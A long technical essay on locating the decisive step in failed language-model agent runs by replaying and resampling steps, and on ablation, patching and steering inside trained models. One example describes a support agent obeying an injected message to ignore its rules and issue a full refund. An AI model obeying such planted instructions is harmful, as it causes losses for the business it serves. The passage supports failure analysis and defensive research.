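With a language-model agent, even an explainer that can repair steps may do badly. *When Failures Propagate* (Pothuru, Setty and Vidra, 2026) changed a fact in a document that an agent had retrieved, let the agent continue, and tested whether several methods could identify the step with the change. Two of the methods were given the correct final answer and could repair a step to check whether that corrected the agent's answer. In 51 failures where the error was in the second step, the method that held the other steps fixed after a repair found the error 59% of the time, while the method that let the agent continue after a repair found it 14% of the time. A language model that was given the correct answer but only read the transcript found it 49% of the time, which doesn't differ significantly from 59%.

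The 14% probably arises because both repair methods test the earliest step first. If the agent continues from a repaired first step, it searches again at the second step and may retrieve a clean document. The failure then disappears, and the method attributes it to the first step, although the planted error was in the second. Repairing the first step did have an effect, but that effect included removing the error in the second.

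CausalLoss-Fin evaluates no language models and lists this as a limit on how far its results apply. Its agent-only method substitutes a chosen action, while some published methods draw a new action from the agent. The two are equivalent only when the agent always acts the same way. The preprint also says that no language model had ever run in the simulation, but Sharma reports results for three on 86 episodes. These models used the probe in 99.6% of episodes. The most accurate one was right 93.0% of the time, the same as the finality gate, but its mean loss was $13.99 compared with the gate's $6.30. Faulty messages do little harm to an agent that decides from the probe, so the large infrastructure effects measured for the rule-based policy and the ReAct loop may be much smaller for language models, even in the same simulation.

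## Language-model agents whose later steps are random

The policies in the payment simulation always respond to the same reports in the same way, so one re-run shows what a repair would have changed. A language-model agent usually draws each action at random from the probabilities its model computes. If an engineer changes one step of a failed run and the agent then succeeds, the success may be due to the change or to chance in the later steps.

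*Causal Agent Replay*, a single-author preprint from June 2026, gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The refund call caused the loss, but the decisive step was the one before it, when the agent decided to refund. Language models that read such transcripts rarely find the decisive step, and their best accuracy on Who&When, a collection of labelled failures, is about 14%. The labels in such collections are also open to doubt. *ReplayRCA* cites a finding that always naming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on existing collections, but hardly better than chance on failures whose decisive step a replay can confirm.

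### Redrawing one step

*Causal Agent Replay* describes a run as a chain of states, actions and tool results that ends in an outcome between 0 and 1. An engineer can intervene at step $k$ in five ways.

| Intervention | What happens at step k |
|---|---|
| Resample | The agent draws its action again from the same probabilities |
| Force an action | The engineer's action replaces the agent's |
| Force an observation | The engineer's text replaces the tool's result |
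| Edit the context | The agent decides from a changed history |
| Swap the policy | Another model takes over from this step |

The agent then makes every later decision again. The software uses many such continuations to estimate the share that end badly and the difference from the factual run, with a confidence interval for each.

Attribution is based on resampling because that way nobody has to propose a better action. But resampling a step also resamples every step after it. If the second step of a run is pivotal, resampling an irrelevant first step also resamples the second, which can change the outcome and make the first step appear to matter. To handle this, the preprint uses a *point-of-commitment* rule that selects the latest step whose interval excludes zero. Resampling after that step no longer rescues the run.

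The author tested the software on two artificial structures. In one, the middle of three steps was pivotal, and the rule found it. In the other, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. The software estimated Shapley values there by holding some steps at their factual actions and redrawing the rest. The expected total was $1 - q^2 = 0.91$, which implies that a redrawn step goes wrong with probability $q = 0.3$. The outcome is then bad with probability 1 if both steps stay as they were, 0.3 if one does and 0.09 if neither does. Each step's Shapley value is therefore

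$$\tfrac12\bigl[(0.3 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.3)\bigr] = 0.455$$

The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, with about 0 for a third, irrelevant step and a sum of 0.909.

Resampling one step at a time gives different results. Resampling the first of the two steps also resamples the second, and lowers the probability of a bad outcome by 0.91. Resampling only the second lowers it by 0.70. These effects add up to 1.61, the same kind of double counting that occurs with conjunctive message faults. The point-of-commitment rule would identify only the second step, although the two steps are equally responsible.

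### Three effects on a four-step chain

The preprint leaves open how to separate a step's own contribution from the new luck that follows it. Mahale takes up this problem with the artificial chain mentioned at the start, which is small enough to solve by hand. Its steps are

$$a_0, a_1, a_2 \in \{0,1\} \text{ with equal chances}, \qquad a_3 = \begin{cases} a_1 & \text{if } u_3 < q \\ 1 - a_1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

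and its outcome is $y = w\,a_1 + (1-w)\,a_3$, with $q = 0.9$ and $w = 0.5$. The number $u_3$ is a random draw between 0 and 1. We can read $a_1 = 1$ as retrieving a wrong record, $a_3 = 1$ as making a wrong payment and $y$ as the harm. Steps 0 and 2 are *inert*, meaning that they have no influence on the outcome. In the factual run the actions are 0, 1, 1, 1 and $u_3$ is 0.770, so the harm is 1.

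Let $a_k'$ be a new draw at step $k$ and $u_{>k}$ the random draws of all later steps. There are three ways to measure what the new draw changes:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{TE}_{\text{marg}}(k) &= E\bigl[Y \mid do(a_k := a_k'),\ \text{new } u_{>k}\bigr] - y^{\text{fact}} \\
\mathrm{TE}_{\text{crn}}(k) &= E\bigl[Y \mid do(a_k := a_k'),\ u_{>k} = u_{>k}^{\text{fact}}\bigr] - y^{\text{fact}} \\
\mathrm{DE}(k) &= E\bigl[Y \mid do(a_k := a_k'),\ a_{>k} := a_{>k}^{\text{fact}}\bigr] - y^{\text{fact}}
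\end{aligned}$$

The *marginal total effect* lets later steps respond with new random draws, as in *Causal Agent Replay*. The total effect under *common random numbers*, $\mathrm{TE}_{\text{crn}}$, lets them respond with the factual run's draws. The direct effect, $\mathrm{DE}$, holds the later actions themselves at their factual values. The *mediated effect*, which passes through later steps, is $\mathrm{TE}_{\text{crn}} - \mathrm{DE}$.

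Redrawing step 1 retrieves the wrong record half the time. With $u_3$ still at 0.770, the acting step follows the record, so the harm is 1 or 0 and averages 0.5. The total effect is $-0.50$. If we instead hold the payment at 1, the harm is 1 or 0.5 and averages 0.75, so the direct effect is $-0.25$ and the other $-0.25$ passes through the payment.

| Step | Marginal total | Total, common random numbers | Direct | Mediated |
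|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, inert | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, retrieves | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2, inert | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, acts | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

In the first column, inert step 0 has the same effect as the decisive retrieval at step 1. Mahale proves that this happens in every run of the chain. Whether the agent restarts from step 0 or step 1, it redraws both steps that matter, so the expected harm is 0.5 and both effects equal $0.5 - y^{\text{fact}}$. Steps 2 and 3 also have equal effects, because restarting from either one keeps the retrieval fixed and redraws only the payment. More continuations would make the estimates more precise, but the effects would still be equal. With common random numbers, redrawing an inert step changes nothing, so its effect is exactly zero.

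Subtracting the marginal effects of neighbouring steps can separate inert steps from the others, which no threshold on those effects can do. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimate an agent's chance of success after each step and credit the step with the change. We can follow the expected harm through the chain in the same way.

| | Start | After step 0 | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
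|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The steps contribute 0, 0.45, 0 and 0.05. These are the differences between successive marginal effects with the sign reversed, so an engineer can identify the inert steps here without reusing any random draws. The estimates are noisier, though, because each contribution is the difference between two averages.

### When the decisive step gets exactly zero

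Under common random numbers, an inert step always gets zero, but a step that influenced the outcome can also get zero. Suppose $u_3$ is 0.95, so the acting step does the opposite of what the record says. The agent retrieves the wrong record but does not make the payment, and the harm is 0.5.

We now redraw the retrieval and keep $u_3$ at 0.95. If the agent retrieves the wrong record again, the harm is 0.5 as before. If it retrieves the right one, the acting step makes the wrong payment and the harm is also 0.5, so the total effect of the decisive step is zero. If we instead hold the payment at its factual value of 0, the harm is 0.5 or 0, with an average of 0.25, so the direct effect is $-0.25$. The mediated effect is $+0.25$, which cancels the direct effect.

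This happens in the 10% of runs where the acting step goes against the record. Mahale ran the software on 300 simulated runs, and this happened in 18 of them. In those 18, the total effect was always zero, while the direct effect averaged 0.254 in size. The retrieval's marginal effect is also zero in these runs, and inert step 2 has a marginal effect of $+0.45$. The expected harm still rises from 0.50 to 0.95 at the retrieval, then falls back to 0.50 at the acting step, so Shen and colleagues' method would credit both steps.

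The cancellation is exact only because the two paths have equal weight. In general, the total effect of the retrieval in such a run is $0.5 - w$. At $w = 0.4$ it is $+0.10$, compared with $-0.50$ in an ordinary run. A small effect with the opposite sign may be harder to notice than an exact zero. Mahale found exact zeros in 13% of runs at $w = 0.5$ and in none at five other weights.

Opposing paths also make it risky to report what share of an effect passes through later steps. If the harm is $0.2a_1 - 0.8a_3$, the total effect of the retrieval in the original run is $+0.30$ and its direct effect is $-0.10$, so the mediated effect is $+0.40$, or 133% of the total. Mahale compares this to a retrieved document that supports approving an application but also causes a later check to raise a flag. The original plan for the preprint was to rank steps by this share, but it now leaves out steps with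 opposing paths and reports how many there were.

A step's measured effect can also be zero because resampling never changed the action. If $q$ is 1, the acting step always follows the record, so every redraw produces the same payment and every measured effect of that step is zero, even though forcing the payment from 1 to 0 would halve the harm. The same problem arises when an agent always calls the same tool at a given step. Evaluators should therefore report how often a redraw changed the action. If none did, they have learned nothing about the step's influence and need to force a different action.

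The direct effect avoids the cancellation in the chain, but measuring it can require runs that the agent would rarely produce. In the original run, measuring it means combining a corrected record with the wrong payment, which the agent would make only 10% of the time. Mahale recommends reporting this probability separately for redraws that changed the action. Averaged over all redraws, the probability is one half for any value of $q$, because the likely and unlikely cases balance out.

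### Which step to blame

In 52 of the 60 runs of the chain described earlier, the point-of-commitment rule selected the acting step, while the retrieval had the largest effect under common random numbers. By the formulas above, the other eight should be the runs in which the acting step went against the record. In those runs, the retrieval has no total effect and the acting step has an effect of magnitude 0.45, so both methods select the acting step.

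The two answers are useful for different repairs. The acting step is the last place where another draw could have prevented the payment, so it is a sensible place for a final check. Someone who wants fewer wrong payments overall may need to fix the retrieval step, even if a final check would have stopped this one. Anyone reporting a failure should say whether they are identifying the last chance to prevent the harm or the step with the largest effect.

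Which step the point-of-commitment rule selects also depends on how many continuations the engineer runs. Redrawing the acting step in the original run changes the payment only one time in ten. With eight continuations, there is a 43% chance that none changes the payment, in which case the rule would select an earlier step. With thousands, the rule would almost always select the acting step, although that step's effect is only 0.05.

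Shen and colleagues found a similar gap between the two kinds of step in a real coding agent. They studied 47 failed attempts to fix bugs in open-source software, using an average of 331 continuations per attempt. For each attempt, they looked for the largest drop in the chance of success and the *point of no return*, the earliest step from which they could be confident that this chance stayed below 15%. The point of no return is similar to the point of commitment but uses a different threshold. It came a median of six steps after the largest drop.

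In 30 of the 47 failures, no single step accounted for half of the drops in the agent's chance of success. Asking which step was decisive in those failures has no good answer, even with measurement. When simulated on the estimated curves, the measurement procedure found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. Four language models that read the transcripts also did badly. The measured chance of success did not drop at 64 of the 95 different steps they named.

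The curves were still useful for deciding when to start over. The team made 240 new attempts from points where a fresh start looked better than continuing, and 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. Each continuation had only the steps left over from the original limit, and about 31% ran out, so some of the late drops were caused by the step limit rather than a bad decision.

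*Credit Without Ground Truth* shows how uncertain the effect of a single step can be. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the study compared the agent's action at each of 172 steps with four alternatives. It ran 16 continuations for each action, then repeated the measurement with new random draws, for a total of 27,520 continuations. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.736, but their rankings had a correlation of only 0.330. In the second set, the interval for the effect excluded zero at just 3 of the 172 steps. The intervals are conservative because they allow for all five actions at once. With these intervals, a rule that picks the latest step with a clear effect would have picked none of the four tested steps in at least 40 of the 43 runs.

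### Reusing a language model's draws

In the chain, the random draw after step 1 is a single number. A language model makes a new draw for every *token* (a word or piece of a word), and changing an earlier step changes the probabilities of all later tokens. The engineer therefore has to decide what it means to use the same draw with different probabilities.

Suppose a model chooses among tokens A, B and C. In the factual run their probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the model produces B. After an intervention they are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. One sampling method lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and picks the token where a random number falls. B occupies 0.2 to 0.6 before the intervention and 0.4 to 0.8 after it. Reusing the random number from the factual run therefore gives B again only half the time, even though B's probability has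 not changed.

A second approach, *Gumbel-max sampling*, adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the largest sum. The engineer reuses these numbers in the rerun. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) explains the advantage with two tokens whose probabilities change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3. If the model produced the first token originally, it will produce it again, because that token has become relatively more likely. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how to infer suitable random numbers from an existing text if nobody saved the original ones.

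Mahale recommends a third approach called *maximal coupling*. It always keeps the factual token unless that token has become less likely, in which case it sometimes switches to a token that has become more likely. No other approach makes the two runs agree more often on a token.

| Approach | Keeps B in the example | Same token on average |
|---|---|---|
| One number on a line | 50% | 60% |
| Gumbel-max | 83% | 73% |
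| Maximal coupling | 100% | 80% |

All three approaches produce each token with the right probability, but they give different answers about what would have happened in this particular run. The model's probabilities aren't enough to determine which answer is right. A total effect measured with common random numbers is therefore exact only for a given way of reusing the draws.

This also affects the exact zero in the chain, which arises because the same $u_3$ makes the acting step contradict whatever record it receives. Suppose the acting step is instead a language model choosing between paying and not paying, with the same probabilities as before. In the problem run, the agent retrieved the wrong record and did not pay. With the right record, not paying becomes more likely, so all three approaches keep that choice and the total effect is $-0.25$ instead of zero. Both versions of the chain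 would produce the same log of actions and probabilities. Cancellation can still occur when a later step reliably counteracts an earlier one, as with the document that triggers a check.

The choice of approach matters more with a vocabulary of realistic size. On artificial distributions whose total variation distance was 0.18, maximal coupling gave the same token 82% of the time for every vocabulary size tested. Placing tokens on a line gave the same token between 0.4% and 63% of the time, with the lowest figure for 100,000 tokens. Mahale has not tried any of this on a language model. Maximal coupling requires the factual run's probabilities at every token, so the engineer must save them or compute them again.

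### Hardware, tools and an experiment nobody ran

Even saved draws do little to help repeat a run if the model computes slightly different probabilities the second time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a report by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to the number of requests a server handles together. That number changes the order in which the hardware adds values, and rounding makes the sum depend on the order. A tiny difference can then change which token is chosen.

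The company requested 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0 and received 80 different ones. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the number of requests, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test, the improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

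Someone who runs their own model can accept that drawback, but a customer of a hosted model usually can't make the change. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated four calls to a hosted model with the same seed and got a different answer each time, whereas all 34 calls they repeated on a model they served themselves matched. Four calls are too few to estimate how often answers differ. *Causal Agent Replay* measures how often a replay repeats the original action, but as Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out, the preprint gives no figure. Under Mahale's rule, a difference smaller than the variation between unchanged re-runs should not count as an effect.

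Rerunning an agent's steps can also repeat real actions taken through its tools. Redrawing the refund step 20 times with a real payment service could issue 20 refunds. *Causal Agent Replay* uses *mocked* tools, which imitate real ones without changing anything outside the test. Mahale proposes labeling every tool as safe or unsafe to run again, and having the replay software block the unsafe ones and record each blocked call. Blocking these calls could bias the result, because the continuations that call the refund tool are the ones that show whether the failure happens again.

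Mahale also planned an experiment on whether the records that companies already keep can identify the steps with the largest effects. It would use existing monitoring tools to rank the steps of real decisions by how long they took, how much text they produced and whether they were the final action, then compare each ranking with the steps' effects under common random numbers. Mahale predicts a rank correlation below 0.5, and expects the rankings to place late and wordy steps higher even when their effects are no larger. The experiment needed a live system making regulated decisions, such as credit assessments, and none was available. The preprint therefore gives the full plan but no result, and its estimators have so far been checked only on artificial chains.

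## Components inside trained language models

The choice of each word may be the only random part of a language-model agent's run. Everything before that choice is arithmetic on fixed weights, and anyone who has the weights can interrupt it. A researcher can read a component's activity, delete or overwrite it, let the remaining layers finish, and compare the next-word probabilities before the model draws a word. Unlike a hand-built network, a trained model has no known correct attribution, so researchers have to measure the effects of interventions.

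Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an *attention* sublayer moves information between positions, and a small network called an *MLP* works on each position separately. Both add their output to the vector, and researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. The model then turns the vector at the last position into a *logit* for every possible next token, and a higher logit means a more probable token. A component can be a whole sublayer, part of one, or a single direction in the residual stream.

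### Four ways to change a component

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this field, define the effect of a component $S$ on an input $x$ as

$$s_S(x) = M(x) - M(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]})$$

where $M$ is a number computed from the output, such as the logit of the right answer, and $\tilde h$ is the activity that replaces the component's own. The methods differ in their choice of $\tilde h$.

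In *zero ablation*, the researcher runs the prompt twice, the second time with the component's output replaced by zeros, and measures the difference between the results. In normal use, however, the component may never output all zeros. In *mean ablation*, the researcher instead replaces the output with its average over many texts, so the difference shows what the component does on this prompt beyond what it usually does.

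In *patching*, the researcher runs a second prompt, saves the component's activity and inserts it into a run on the first prompt. The effect depends on how the two prompts differ. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) uses pairs that differ in only one noun, verb or adjective. The model in that study answered only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts correctly, too few for measuring changes in accuracy. The researchers instead measured how much a patch changed the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which doesn't show whether the answer improved.

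*Steering* adds a chosen direction to the residual stream and compares the run with one that has less of what the direction represents. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe a test on a model that seemed to be planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". Researchers added the difference between a vector reconstructed from a description mentioning "mouse" and one reconstructed from a description mentioning "rabbit". The line then ended with "mouse" about half the time.

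The choice of method can change which component looks more important. Suppose components A and B each add their activity to the logit of the right answer. A's activity is 10 on the prompt, 9 on average and 10 on a second prompt. B's is 3, 0 and −2. Setting the activity to zero lowers the logit by 10 for A and 3 for B, so A looks more important. B looks more important under the other two methods. Substituting the average lowers the logit by 1 for A and 3 for B, and substituting the activity from the second prompt lowers it by 0 for A and 5 for B.

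| Method | What replaces the activity | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | 10 | 3 |
| Mean ablation | The average over many texts | 1 | 3 |
| Patching | The activity on the second prompt | 0 | 5 |
| Steering | The original activity plus 1 | −1 | −1 |

All eight effects are exact. Zero ablation ranks A first because A contributes a lot on every prompt, but A does almost nothing to distinguish this prompt from others. Reporting only that "removing A lowers the logit by 10" omits the comparison needed to interpret the number.

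A researcher can also replace part of a component's activity. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), which studies how a model's earlier answers influence its later ones, ablates a single direction $u$ by changing the vector $h$ to

$$h - \bigl((h \cdot u) - m\bigr)\,u$$

where $m$ is the average amount of $u$ over 100 encyclopedia passages. This leaves the rest of the vector alone. The study also checks whether the ablation damages the model's general performance, by measuring how well it still predicts ordinary text and answers exam questions.

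### SHAP scores for sparse-autoencoder features

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites a model's activity as a sum of directions from a large dictionary, using only a few at a time. Each direction is called a *feature*, and a feature's activity is its coefficient in the sum. People often find features easier to interpret than individual neurons, but an interpretable feature may have no effect on the model's output.

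Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP scores can identify the features that matter. They used GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and an autoencoder that divides its activity after layer 7 into 32,768 features. They trained two *probes*, small classifiers that predict from these features whether a film review is positive. The linear probe was 76% accurate, and the other, a small neural network that used 116 of the features, was 74% accurate. They used SHAP to explain the probes' outputs.

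Xie and Al-Moubayed intervened on GPT-2 itself. They used an autoencoder to encode its activity as features, set one feature to zero or raised it by half its typical active level, converted the features back and let the later layers run. They measured the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful" as the next word after the review. The autoencoder rebuilds the activity imperfectly, so even a run with no edit differs from normal GPT-2. They therefore compared each edited run with one in which they encoded and decoded the activity without editing it. This removes the reconstruction error from the comparison, though both runs are of a slightly degraded model.

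The table shows rank correlations across the 116 features when the researchers raised each feature at the last token. "Importance" compares the sizes of the scores and effects, and "direction" also includes their signs. A star marks results that stayed significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| SHAP, neural probe | 0.279* | −0.157 |
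| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410* |

SHAP therefore weakly predicted the size of the effects and did not predict their direction. For the neural probe, results from SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated much more strongly with one another, at between 0.42 and 0.80. All three methods explained the same probe, so they could easily agree about it and still be wrong about GPT-2.

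The number of features tested also mattered. When the features were raised at every token instead of only the last, SHAP's importance correlation on the neural probe was −0.298 for one random sample of 20 features and 0.210 for all 116. An evaluator who tested only that sample could have reported that SHAP's importance scores were misleading.

The linear probe's average SHAP scores did not predict the direction of the effects because positive and negative scores cancel in the average. The SHAP score of feature $j$ on one review is $w_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $x_j$ is the feature's activity and $\mu_j$ is its average over 100 reference reviews. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged these scores over 2,000 other reviews from the same dataset. Apart from sampling error, the average of $x_j$ over those reviews is also $\mu_j$, so every feature's average score should be about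 zero, with an arbitrary sign. The probe's weights keep their signs and predicted the direction of the effects fairly well.

### Controlling for feature activity

SHAP can also score the features separately for each review. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested these local scores against the averages, this time by ablating features on 100 reviews. The local scores seemed to predict the size of the effects far better.

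| Probe and features compared | Local scores | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, all candidates | 0.414 | −0.269 |
| Linear, active features only | 0.202 | 0.285 |
| Neural, all candidates | 0.345 | −0.223 |
| Neural, active features only | 0.077 | 0.371 |

Local scores did better than average scores mostly because they reflect which features are active in a given review. On average, only 23 of the 116 features are active in a review, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, but its average score can still be high. Among active features, local scores did no better than average scores for the linear probe and clearly worse for the neural one.

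The local scores still did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.144 compared with −0.311 for the linear probe. Xie and Al-Moubayed correctly conclude that averaging destroys information about direction, but the −0.311 is weaker evidence for this than it looks. All 100 reviews share one set of average scores, so if a few features have the wrong sign by chance, the same errors count repeatedly.

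Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited reviews so that they knew what had changed. When they appended a clause such as "it was" plus a sentiment word, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't 79% of the time. When they deleted a review's only sentiment word, the figure was 52%, about chance. Xie and Al-Moubayed take this to mean that attribution detects the presence of a cause more reliably than its absence. Position may also matter, because the appended word comes right before the end of the text, where the probe reads the features, while a deleted word can be anywhere.

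### The probe is not the model

Xie and Al-Moubayed used SHAP to explain a probe, but their interventions changed GPT-2 itself. They chose this deliberately, because people study such features to learn about the language model. The choice affects how the weak correlations should be interpreted. For the linear probe, a SHAP score is exactly the change in the probe's output when a feature moves from its reference average to its actual value, so the weak correlations can't be due to SHAP misdescribing the probe. A probe can use any information present at layer 7, whether or not GPT-2's later layers use it.

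The study is good evidence against using explanations of a probe to find the features that GPT-2 relies on. It is only weak evidence of how well SHAP would do if it explained the difference between the two logits directly. Reading the probe's output after each edit would have helped separate SHAP's error about the probe from the probe's error about GPT-2. The same two kinds of error arose with the random forest and Postgres.

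An explanation of a substitute network can pass a test on the original model. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2025 experiment in which researchers asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In a more readable network trained to imitate parts of Claude, a "Texas" feature appeared to lead to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced this feature with one for California, Claude itself answered "Sacramento". Because the features came from the substitute but the effect was measured in Claude, a substitute that was wrong about this step would probably have failed this test.

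### Attribution and patching in reward models

A *reward model* takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number for the answer's quality. Developers use it to train chat models. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared attribution with patching in two 32-layer reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM.

The reward is easy to divide among components because the residual stream is a sum. If $h$ is the final vector at the last token and $w$ is the weight vector that turns it into a reward, then, ignoring a final normalization step,

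$$r = w \cdot h + b = w \cdot h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell}\bigl(w \cdot \mathrm{attn}_\ell + w \cdot \mathrm{mlp}_\ell\bigr) + b$$

Here $h_{\text{embed}}$ is the token's initial vector and $b$ is a constant. Each term in the sum is the attribution of one of 64 components, each an attention sublayer or an MLP. For the patching test, Nadaf ran the model on the better of two answers and replaced one component's activity with its activity on the worse answer. The table shows the rank correlations between the sizes of the attributions and those of the patching effects.

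| Answer pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the helpfulness pair in Skywork, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91, but patching had the largest effects in the first two MLPs, at 30.31 and 11.53, and the first attention sublayer, at 6.09. On the correctness pair, patching had the largest effects in attention sublayers in the middle of the model.

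Each correlation comes from a single pair of answers. Nadaf used the first pair in each of three categories for this comparison, and used the roughly 695 pairs per model mentioned in the abstract for other analyses. Patching all 64 components took about 30 minutes per pair, compared with 10 seconds for attribution, so patching all 695 pairs would have taken about two weeks per model. Nadaf acknowledges that the figures apply to specific examples and not to answers in general.

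Attribution and patching also measure different effects. Attribution counts only what a component itself writes into the final vector (its direct effect), while patching also includes the responses of all later layers (its total effect). The first MLP may write almost nothing that directly affects the reward, but it can still affect the reward through the later layers, which all use its output.

The position of the patched activity matters too. Attribution uses activity at the last token, while Nadaf's patches replace activity along the whole sequence. *Written Once, Read Differently* shows how much position and layer can matter. In a conversation where a model had answered "No", the researchers replaced the activity at the answer token with that of a "Yes". In the lowest layers, this reproduced the answer's whole influence on what came later. In higher layers the effect shrank because later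 tokens had already picked up the answer, so a small effect there doesn't mean that the answer was unimportant.

### A patch that may have missed

Nadaf found that patching the late MLPs with the largest attributions had almost no effect, and explained this by *compensation*, meaning that other parts of the model make up for the change. Compensation can't explain the result for the last MLP. Only the normalization step and the reward calculation come after it, so no other component can make up for the change. Replacing its activity at the last token should change the reward by roughly the difference between its contributions to the two answers.

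A likelier reason is how the software handles answers of different lengths. It copies activity only at positions that both sequences have. If the better answer is longer, its last token keeps its original activity. The last MLP affects the reward only through that token, so patching it has no effect, however much it contributes. If this happened on the helpfulness pair, part of the negative correlation comes from the software rather than the model.

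The effect of patching the first MLP also looks suspiciously large. Patching every component would turn one run into the other, changing the reward by the gap between the two answers' rewards. For helpfulness pairs in Skywork, this gap averages 6.4, but patching the first MLP alone changed the reward by 30.31. The two answers contain different words, so the activity copied into a position usually comes from a different word than the one already there. The patch may have disrupted the model instead of making it score the better answer like the worse one.

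Nadaf's six comparisons show that attribution and patching can disagree sharply, but not that attribution ranks the components wrongly. A fairer test would use answers of equal length that differ in a few words, and would also patch the last token alone. Attribution and patching should then nearly agree for the last MLP, so comparing them there would be a useful check on the software.

### Activity the model never produces

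Replacing a word's activity with that of an unrelated word can put the model into an off-distribution state, one that did not occur in training. The later layers still produce an output, and the effect can be measured exactly, but the measured effect may reflect how the model handles nonsense. Zero ablation has the same problem if the component is never inactive in normal use.

Nadaf's library includes a check based on *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). The check measures how far the patched activity lies from the activity on normal answers, relative to how much that activity usually varies. It labels a distant patch harmless if the effect is small and "pernicious" if the effect is large, because the patch may have set off an unrelated mechanism. The check flags large effects without correcting them, since they could also be genuine.

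*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) applies a similar check to Google's language model Gemma 3. The researchers compared the model's activity before and after steering, patching and adding noise. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, stayed above 0.99, and the length of the vectors changed by at most 10%. They conclude that the interventions stayed well within normal variation. This is true of the lengths, but they give 0.997 to 1.000 as the normal range for cosine similarity, so a value above 0.99 could still fall outside it. Their better argument is that the interventions disturbed the activity about equally at every position tested, but only those at one position affected the model's stated confidence. If general damage were the cause, interventions at the other positions would probably have affected it too.

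Small changes are safer in this respect. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose the weakest steering strength they tried because it already had a measurable effect. But a small change, like a derivative, can miss a feature whose complete removal would matter.

### Other components take over

Later components can compensate for a change to an earlier one wherever they can respond to it. For example, component P might add 4 to the logit of the right answer, while a later component Q adds nothing when P is active but adds 3 when P is switched off.

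| Change | Logit from P and Q | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | |
| Remove P | 3 | 1 |
| Remove Q | 4 | 0 |
| Remove both | 0 | 4 |
| Remove P and hold Q at its original value | 0 | 4 |

Removing P causes a drop of only 1, although P supplied all 4 in the original run. An engineer who wants to delete P needs to know the 1, but explaining how the model produced its answer requires the 4. The 4 can be measured only by making P and Q both inactive, a state that may never occur in normal use, so avoiding compensation can reintroduce off-distribution activity.

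In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with the right name. When they removed the parts of the attention sublayers that copy the name into the answer, other parts took over much of the copying. Barez and colleagues report that recent work still faces this difficulty. A *circuit*, a set of connected components proposed as the mechanism behind a behaviour, typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in that behaviour, and components outside it may handle unusual cases or act as backups.

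Patching in both directions can reveal some of this redundancy. Nadaf's software can copy a component's activity from a run on the worse answer into a run on the better one, which tests whether the component is necessary, or do the reverse, which tests whether it is sufficient. If either of two components is enough to produce a preference, patching one of them has an effect only in the second direction. The reward-model comparison used only the first.

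### Training a model to handle the interventions

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose allowing only interventions that a model's training prepared it for. Their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B on this principle. During training, the model learned to restore random tokens hidden behind a mask, so it can handle a mask as missing information. To measure a token's importance, a user replaces it with the mask and records how far the output logit falls.

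The model also has a layer of named concepts just before the output. Each logit is exactly the sum of these concepts' contributions and a remainder that no concept accounts for. Users may change a concept only within the range of values seen in training. Because only a linear calculation follows this layer, no later component can compensate for the change, so a concept's contribution exactly predicts the effect of removing it from the sum.

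The guarantee covers the concept's effect on the logit but not whether its name is accurate. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Editing this concept would have exactly the predicted effect, but a reader would misunderstand why. The guarantee also doesn't cover how the earlier layers computed the concepts.

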